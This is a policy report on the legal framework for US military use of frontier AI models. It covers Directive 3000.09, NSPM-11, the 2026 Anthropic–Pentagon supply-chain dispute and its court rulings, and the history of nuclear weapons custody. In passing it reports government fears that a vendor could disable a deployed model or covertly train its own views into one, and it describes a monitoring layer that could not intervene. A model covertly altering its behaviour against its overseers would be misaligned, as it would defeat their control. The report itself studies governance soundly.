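# Laws that could govern the US military's use of frontier AI models

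## How military use of AI is decided in the United States

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies build them, and the United States military buys access under contract. What it may then do with them depends on several bodies of rules, from the Constitution down to the usage policy that a company writes for its customers. Congress has contributed little to these rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, lawmakers had not, as of April 2026, legislated on the Defense Department's use of AI models or on how reliable those models must be. Contracts and Pentagon policy fill most of the gap, and the executive branch can change both without a vote in Congress. (Since September 2025 the department has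 also used the name Department of War.)

### What frontier models do for the military

In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It has not published the full range of ways it uses their models, so most of what the public knows comes from the companies and the press. Anthropic has said its models are used for purposes including intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that its model Claude is reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model. News reports also said Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service repeats those reports but gives no detail on how Claude was used.

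Targeting support is more sensitive, and the public record on it is thinner. Military writers use "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, AI automated or advised on steps before and after anyone aimed and fired a weapon in the war in Iran. The contractor Scale AI has promoted a further stage called "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would propose courses of action to commanders and carry out multi-step tasks.

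There is no public evidence that a frontier model runs inside an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once activated. In most reported uses, a model sorts, summarizes or proposes, and a person decides. The difference matters legally because the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy covers weapons but not most other software.

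### The layers of rules

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Years, and rarely |
| Law of war | States acting together by treaty or long practice; the Senate must consent before the US ratifies a treaty | Years to decades |
| Statutes | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months to years |
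| Presidential memoranda | The president | One signature |
| Pentagon directives | The secretary or deputy secretary of defense | Weeks to months |
| Contracts | The department and the company; the government can also terminate | Days to months |
| Company usage policies | The company | Days |

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians and to refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Those duties apply whatever tools a commander uses, but no treaty deals specifically with military AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

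Executive branch policy on military AI can change quickly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced the memorandum on AI and national security that President Biden had signed less than twenty months earlier, in October 2024. Trump gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and ordered yearly reviews of it after that. Guidance issued within the Pentagon can take effect in days. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the department's chief information officer signed new guidance on August 31 and that it took effect on September 8.

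NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to one year, and must report each exception within 30 days to two White House advisers. The memorandum does not require them to report exceptions to Congress, and its closing provisions rule out any right that an outside party could enforce in court.

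Of the rules that govern military use of AI, company usage policies are the easiest to change and the easiest for a large customer to negotiate away. Anthropic's policy forbids using its models to develop or design weapons, yet the company was reportedly willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon, except for two uses it would not allow. The Pentagon responded to such limits with contract language that permits "any lawful use" of a model, whatever the company's own policy, and made this a general policy in early 2026. Under that language, only the law limits how the military can use a model. Where Congress has not legislated on AI, the applicable law is the Constitution, the law of war and statutes written with other technology in mind.

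Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, argued that limits on military use of AI belong in statute and doctrine, because both sides will treat a safeguard as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it. He also described the Pentagon's position that complying with the law is the government's responsibility and that a vendor should not preempt lawful uses by building restrictions into its product. The Pentagon's second argument is about speed. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, noted that the testing required for a weapons review can take longer than developing the next version of a model. Statutes are hard to change, which would help protect safeguards from contract pressure but would also make outdated rules hard to update. A statute that described this year's systems in detail could be out of date before it took effect, and Congress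 would have to pass another to fix it.

### Directive 3000.09

The nearest thing to a general rule on AI and the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. The 90-day deadline in NSPM-11 passed on September 3, 2026. Almost three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton still treated the existing review process as current, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some newer rules may exist that are not public.

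The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is. The definition of an autonomous weapon system above includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which choose and attack targets without further input but which a person can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

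These categories depend on how a force uses a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each engagement, which means the potentially autonomous drone was used as a semi-autonomous weapon. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, on the basis that they are still the group the commander selected.

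Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the three officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. At the second, they check that the weapon has undergone realistic tests, that its operators are trained, that a final legal review is complete, and that there is a system for monitoring the weapon in use. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets requires both reviews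 again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel such as missiles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. The separate duties to test the weapon and assess its legality remain, but they are also department policy. Wood and Hamilton explain that the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under the law of war since 1974 as a matter of policy, and now does so under another directive.

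Outsiders can see little of how this process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the review to specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone strikes.

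The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, quotes a 2018 government paper that called it "a flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. On this reading, a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and judge that the use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon may then find and attack targets without manual control or approval of each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy had never included the phrase "human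 in the loop", and the revision did not add it.

The standard imposes duties on designers and commanders. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and shut functions off. The military services must certify that operators have had that training. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from its operator.

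The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A model that reads drone video and intercepted messages and gives a targeting officer a ranked list of buildings to strike would fall outside it, because the model does not fire anything. If engineers built the same model into a weapon, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the targets, because the definition expressly includes "cuing potential targets to operators". The testing rules and the human-judgment standard would then apply, but the senior review would not. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities. It sets no minimum time for the officer to study a recommendation, and no minimum amount of evidence to examine, before the choice counts as the officer's own.

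The Pentagon's defenders can cite NSPM-11, under which commanders remain responsible and accountable for lawful use whatever software they rely on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026) argues that the software linking the kill chain should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. In a June letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and he mentioned targeting recommendations as well as the weapons themselves.

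### Four kinds of statute

If Congress wanted to set limits itself, it could draw on four designs that it has used before.

- A **custody rule** determines who may physically hold a weapon or system, and on whose order the holder may hand it over. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons in the hands of a civilian commission, which could release them to the military only at the president's direction.
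- A **notice requirement** obliges the executive to tell named members or committees of Congress about an action, either beforehand or within a set time afterwards. One example is AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, which records a duty to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09.
- A **use authorization** allows an action to begin, or to continue past a deadline, only with the approval of a named body or official. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end US involvement in hostilities after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension for withdrawal, unless Congress approves it.
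- A **funding ban** forbids spending public money on a named activity. In the mid-1980s Congress barred spending on tests of an anti-satellite missile against objects in space.

Any of these laws can include a waiver, a power that lets a named official set the rule aside in a particular case.

Congress usually puts such provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write a version, each chamber amends and passes its own, and negotiators then settle on a single text for both chambers to pass and the president to sign. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, which makes the bill attractive to members whose proposals would never get a floor vote alone. The NDAA authorizes programs, while separate appropriations acts provide the money, so a funding ban can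 go into either. Each NDAA from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026 included a reporting duty tied to Directive 3000.09. None made the directive's requirements law, though bills now before Congress would do so for some of them.

Negotiators can drop a provision from the NDAA even after one chamber has passed it, and many limits in the act lapse after a year unless Congress renews them. But presidents seldom veto the NDAA over a single clause, because they want the rest of the bill. When Trump did veto the fiscal 2021 act, both houses overrode him.

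### The constitutional setting

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. It gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, and to make rules "for the government and regulation" of the armed forces. It also bars the Treasury from paying out money unless a law appropriates it, and limits army appropriations to two years. Both branches can therefore claim authority over how the armed forces use a new tool such as AI.

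Courts usually sort such claims with a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike, arguing that the war effort needed steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson described three situations. A president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorization has the most power, since he can add Congress's authority to his own. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on circumstances. Where he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot control.

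Military use of frontier models falls somewhere between the first two situations. Congress funds the department's AI purchases and has given it broad authority to buy, which supports the president's position. But Congress has been mostly silent on what the models may do. A clear statutory limit would move a conflicting order into the third situation.

A current dispute over organization shows how much discretion that silence leaves. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that such a command must be authorized by statute. Yet the officials in charge wrote on November 30 that, if legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

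Even a clear statute does not settle which military decisions belong to the president alone. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a case about military trials, the Supreme Court noted that the president may not disregard limits that Congress has placed on his powers in a proper exercise of its own war powers. The Court has never fully defined how far Congress may control battlefield command. A law telling a commander which targets to strike during a battle would face the strongest objection. Laws about who may hold a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or what public money may buy rest more directly on powers that the Constitution explicitly gives Congress.

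The executive also has an advantage once a military use of AI is under way. To stop it, Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress has not been able to cancel executive actions by a resolution that never goes to the president. With use authorizations or expiring funds, the executive instead needs Congress to act before it can continue.

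## The 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was an established Pentagon supplier before the two disagreed over contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute, and Judge Rita Lin relied largely on uncontested facts in writing it. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had earned a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it received one of the July 2025 awards, a two-year agreement to build AI into the department's work.

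Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the department to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. It prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce either limit.

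### The February deadline

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made that demand general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

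From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, but by February the two sides were also arguing in the press. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Judge Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security,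 which is hard to reconcile with labeling it a supply chain risk.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

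Agencies including the Treasury and NASA cut off access within days. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here", apparently attaching new contract language. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period separate from the 180 days in the January memo.

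### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On March 9, Anthropic filed that petition and a separate case in a federal trial court in California, where it challenged the use of the older law as well as Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

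| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reviewing court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: court blocked the government's measures | April 8: court declined to pause the exclusion |
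| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Position in late 2026 | Ruling in effect as of September 25 | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court undecided in late November |

The D.C. Circuit's decision not to pause the exclusion left the California injunction in place because the two orders covered different measures. Anthropic remained shut out under the 2018 law, while the injunction kept the other measures from taking effect. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly wrote in April that the D.C. Circuit's decision had undone the injunction.

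The D.C. Circuit based its April order on the balance of harms. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also saw Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the exclusion, according to the text of the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

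Lin's August judgment reached the opposite conclusion on almost every point. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, which did not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his own constitutional authority.

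Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees why he is excluding a supplier. Hegseth sent the committees letters, but they did not describe what less drastic steps the department had considered, and Lin found nothing on that subject elsewhere in the record. The letters concerned a purchasing decision, and Section 3252 did not require Hegseth to tell the committees how the department had been using Claude.

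The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the chance that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, gave those words their neutral dictionary meanings, which don't require bad intent. They focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

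In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, adopted Henderson's warning that any contractor able and willing to enforce terms the department finds unreasonable now counts as a risk. Suppliers can avoid being treated as a risk by never asking for such terms, so the ruling makes contracts a weaker way to limit the military's use of AI, even for companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon.

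The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the conflict between the courts. Both courts heard free speech and due process claims arising from the same events and reached opposite conclusions. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the department's judgment on national security. Morse (2026) argued on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

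A complete victory for Anthropic would not settle the original question of whether the military may use a frontier model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, which neither court had to decide. Lin did not order the department to buy Claude, and she wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the secretary of defense, and commanders answer for unlawful orders. Hegseth told the company in February that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On this view, a software company should not approve the military's uses of its product, just as an aircraft manufacturer does not approve the missions its planes fly.

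Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders suggested the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would hardly have time to wait for a vendor to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. She also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

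The Pentagon also argued that the two limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the day before the deadline that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department probably fought the limits anyway because both phrases have unclear boundaries. Someone has to decide when foreign intelligence collection that sweeps in Americans becomes mass surveillance, or when a system that shoots down incoming drones becomes autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wants its own lawyers to decide by applying public law, rather than have a vendor decide by applying a private policy.

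The government's last argument, about trust, changed during the litigation. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during combat. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. In court the government instead raised the concern that Anthropic could quietly train its moral and policy views into the next model before delivery.

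This version is harder to dismiss, because the military will keep needing new models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, faulted Lin for discounting the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Lin's answer was that the department tests every new model before deployment and decides when to deploy it. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

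### Anthropic's case

In his February 26 statement, Amodei accepted that the department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. He based his argument for the two limits on the company's knowledge of its product and on what he saw as gaps in the law.

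Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be. He told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and the Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying they "may prove critical for our national defense".

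The developer usually knows more than the customer about how a model fails, but the department can test reliability itself, and Directive 3000.09 already requires it to test autonomous weapons realistically. A limit that makes sense for the models of February 2026 also needs fresh evidence when much stronger ones replace them, as Anthropic concedes with the phrase "today's technology."

The surveillance argument does not depend on the state of the technology in the same way. Amodei told the department that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". His public example was commercial data, such as records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which federal agencies can buy without a warrant. These records used to be of limited use in bulk because no agency had enough analysts to read them all, but a model can combine them into detailed profiles of millions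 of people.

If those purchases are lawful, "any lawful use" covers them, and the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal protects people less than it seems to. Its assurance about autonomous weapons is weaker still, because no statute prohibits them and Directive 3000.09 permits them after senior review. Parnell's statement about them described what the department wanted at the time, which a later secretary could change.

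Filling gaps in the law is normally Congress's job, which weakens Anthropic's position. Even people who agree with both limits may not want a company to set them, since the next company may choose different ones or none. Several senators responded to the dispute with bills.

### What the other companies accepted

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. None of the four 2025 contractors' contracts is public in full, and some contractors' terms are better known than others'. The table combines the California court record, excerpts that OpenAI published, and press reports.

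| Company | Permitted uses | Control of safety settings | Power to veto a use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before March 2026 | Most military and intelligence uses, with two exclusions | Anthropic trained the model; the department tested and ran it | Contractual only, with no technical means of enforcement | Court record |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons that lean on existing law | OpenAI keeps control and supplies the model through the cloud | No veto over individual missions; it can end the contract if the department breaks the terms | Excerpts and statements from OpenAI |
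| Google | Reportedly any lawful government purpose, with a statement that the parties do not intend mass surveillance or unsupervised autonomous weapons | Google must reportedly help adjust the settings at the government's request | Reportedly none over lawful operations | Press reports, April 2026 |
| xAI | Reportedly all lawful uses | Not public | Not public | Press reports |

On these accounts, OpenAI and Google differ on who controls the filters, which may be the point that matters most in practice. A company that runs its own filters can refuse a request when someone makes it, while one that must loosen them when the government asks can do little more than object. Anthropic had less technical control over its deployment than its public stance might suggest. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, had a monitoring system that recorded risk scores for prompts, but the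 system could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores.

In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, and outsiders cannot check whether he was right without the full contract.

None of the published or reported terms appears to set a penalty for a forbidden use. If the department broke a clause, a company could stop supplying it or sue for money, but courts seldom order the government to carry out a contract. If the company stopped, the department would lose one of several suppliers. Anthropic stood to lose much more by refusing the department's terms. It estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

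### What a contract can and cannot do

Contracts can be revised faster than statutes and be more technically specific. The two sides in this dispute could exchange new drafts within days, and OpenAI and the department amended their deal within days of critics attacking its surveillance language. A contract can specify which version of a model an office may use and who tests it.

The developer's involvement helps as well, because it can change the product itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and no one had to interpret a law. (The government later cited the episode against the company. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.)

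These strengths depend on both sides wanting the limit. Once Hegseth decided he did not want Anthropic's two exclusions, the department could turn to other suppliers, which Anthropic's contract did not bind. By then the restrictions had been in force for two years without the department treating them as a security risk. A contractual limit cannot replace a public rule, however carefully lawyers draft it, because it lasts only as long as the customer tolerates it.

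Contract terms are also mostly hidden from the public. Much of what is known about Anthropic's terms came out because the company sued, and few suppliers will want to do that after seeing how the dispute hurt Anthropic. Citizens who suspect that the department has broken a surveillance clause generally cannot sue to enforce it, because they are not parties to the contract. Congress is not a party either. A committee can demand documents or hold a hearing, but it cannot block a use for breaking a company's terms. Even the company may not know that its terms have been broken, since Anthropic could not read the department's prompts.

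NSPM-11 bars suppliers from blocking or altering military AI without approval, which leaves even less room for such limits. It is unclear how far this rule applies to a company's own safety filters, but the question is bound to come up when a company such as OpenAI renegotiates its contract.

### The National Security Agency's request

The New York Times reported that in early December 2026 another part of the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, informally asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency breaks foreign codes and protects government communications. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both labs had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government.

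On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describing close consultation with the government over what to disclose and when. The labs announced no pause and defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also promised to move most of their systems to newer encryption by mid-2027. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the labs were also restricting access to the research.

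The government had strong reasons to ask, since details of an unpatched weakness could help an attacker and Congress could not have written a statute in time. But compliance was voluntary, and the labs noted that American companies are not the only ones doing this kind of research. The agency also needed the cooperation of a company that the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk nine months earlier.

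## Nuclear weapons and civilian custody, 1946 to 1967

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about what the military could do with a model it was already running. With the atomic bomb, Congress first considered whether the military should hold the weapon at all. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the best-known American custody rule, gave custody to civilians. The rule worked as written for about four years. By 1967 civilians had handed over every finished weapon to the military, though Congress had never repealed the rule.

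### The 1946 Act

The Army had run the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the bomb. An early postwar bill would have let serving officers sit on the board governing atomic energy, but Congress rejected it. The law that President Truman signed in August 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly the plutonium and enriched uranium that fuel a bomb, and of every atomic weapon and weapon part. The law barred anyone else from making, transferring or acquiring an atomic weapon without the commission's authorization.

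The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records the arguments people made at the time for civilian control. They said that scientists would cooperate more readily with civilians, that other countries would find the program less alarming, and that under the Constitution, control of such a force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president. The government later declassified the secret study with many numbers and place names blacked out.

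The armed forces kept some influence. A military officer had to run the commission's Division of Military Application, and a Military Liaison Committee had a right to know about all the commission's weapons-related work. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the matter to the president.

The Act also let the president waive the custody rule. He could "from time to time" direct the commission to deliver weapons or fissionable material to the services "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". The clause set no limit on how many weapons he could hand over or for how long. He did not have to declare an emergency, get the commission's agreement or report to Congress himself. The military gained possession of the weapons through this waiver.

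### Truman's refusal in 1948

The Atomic Energy Commission had few weapons in its custody at first. In April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. Truman was shocked, according to the Department of Defense's history.

The services wanted custody of the atomic bombs, and the Berlin crisis made their request urgent. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the city's western sectors, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States. On July 21, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. He argued that split responsibility could cause confusion in a surprise attack, because the Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs but the military would have to assemble and deliver them. He also argued that crews needed to handle a weapon in peacetime to trust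 it in war, and that the services could store bombs closer to where they would need them.

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Pentagon, quotes the head of the Strategic Air Command as saying in 1948 that up to five days would pass before a single bomb-carrying plane could take off. He also wanted the Air Force to control the stockpile.

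Lilienthal answered that the bomb was a unique instrument with worldwide political consequences, and that the commission's scientists could look after it better. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. Truman cared most about who would decide to use them. He had told Forrestal a week earlier that he did not intend "to have some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide" when to drop one.

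Two days after the hearing, Truman rejected the military's request for custody, citing public policy, the close tie between custody and weapons research, and the state of the world. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman told him that the coming election had also influenced the decision and that they could revisit the question afterwards. Rivalry among the services may have hurt their case as well. Truman's budget director told Lilienthal that it would be terrible to give atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

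The Act would have allowed Truman to say yes. The bombs stayed in civilian hands in 1948 because this president wanted them there.

### How the bombs changed hands

Civilian custody soon depended on soldiers. In 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as a set of duties, including accounting for, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons. By 1950 the military was doing much of this work under the commission's supervision. At one storage site, called Baker, the commission had 11 employees and the military had about 500.

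The design of the early bombs made a gradual handover easier. The nuclear core was a separate capsule, which a crew inserted into the rest of the bomb before use, so the president could transfer the casing, explosives and electronics while the commission kept the core. In March 1950 the commission itself proposed giving up the non-nuclear parts. The Pentagon's general counsel advised in April that the president could order such transfers and that no law prevented the department from accepting them. In June Truman approved the transfer of 90 sets for training. After the Korean War broke out later that month, he sent more abroad, and by the end of July 89 sets were in Britain.

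Truman released the first nine complete bombs on April 6, 1951, assigning them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his representative. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, had expected to present his views before any such decision, but by the time he heard of the request and got to the White House, Truman had already approved it. The bombs went to Guam in late June. Wainstein and colleagues report that a month before the decision, Dean had told the liaison committee that civilian custody was an empty concept because the military already did so much of the work.

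In September 1952 Truman approved the broader principle that the Defense Department should have custody of all weapons overseas, and of as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The commission would keep the rest.

President Eisenhower applied that principle on a large scale. In June 1953 he let the military take nuclear cores to match the non-nuclear parts it already held on ships and at some bases abroad. In December 1954 he approved a plan to store complete weapons at bomber bases in the United States. The stockpile grew from about 1,200 weapons in mid-1953 to about 12,300 in mid-1959.

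In August 1955 Eisenhower made an exception for weapons with yields above 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which would stay in the commission's custody even at military bases. The commission therefore posted civilian custodians at air bases and on ships. The Joint Chiefs complained that the arrangement slowed the forces. A commander who expected an attack could not load a complete high-yield weapon until the formal transfer order came, and a plane that left its base without the core would have to land again before it could strike.

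In 1956 the commission gave way and agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, so no commission employee had to be aboard. In February 1957 Eisenhower extended this to every place where the military had such weapons. Two years later he dropped the exception and gave the military custody of all the weapons it had distributed to its forces, whatever their yield.

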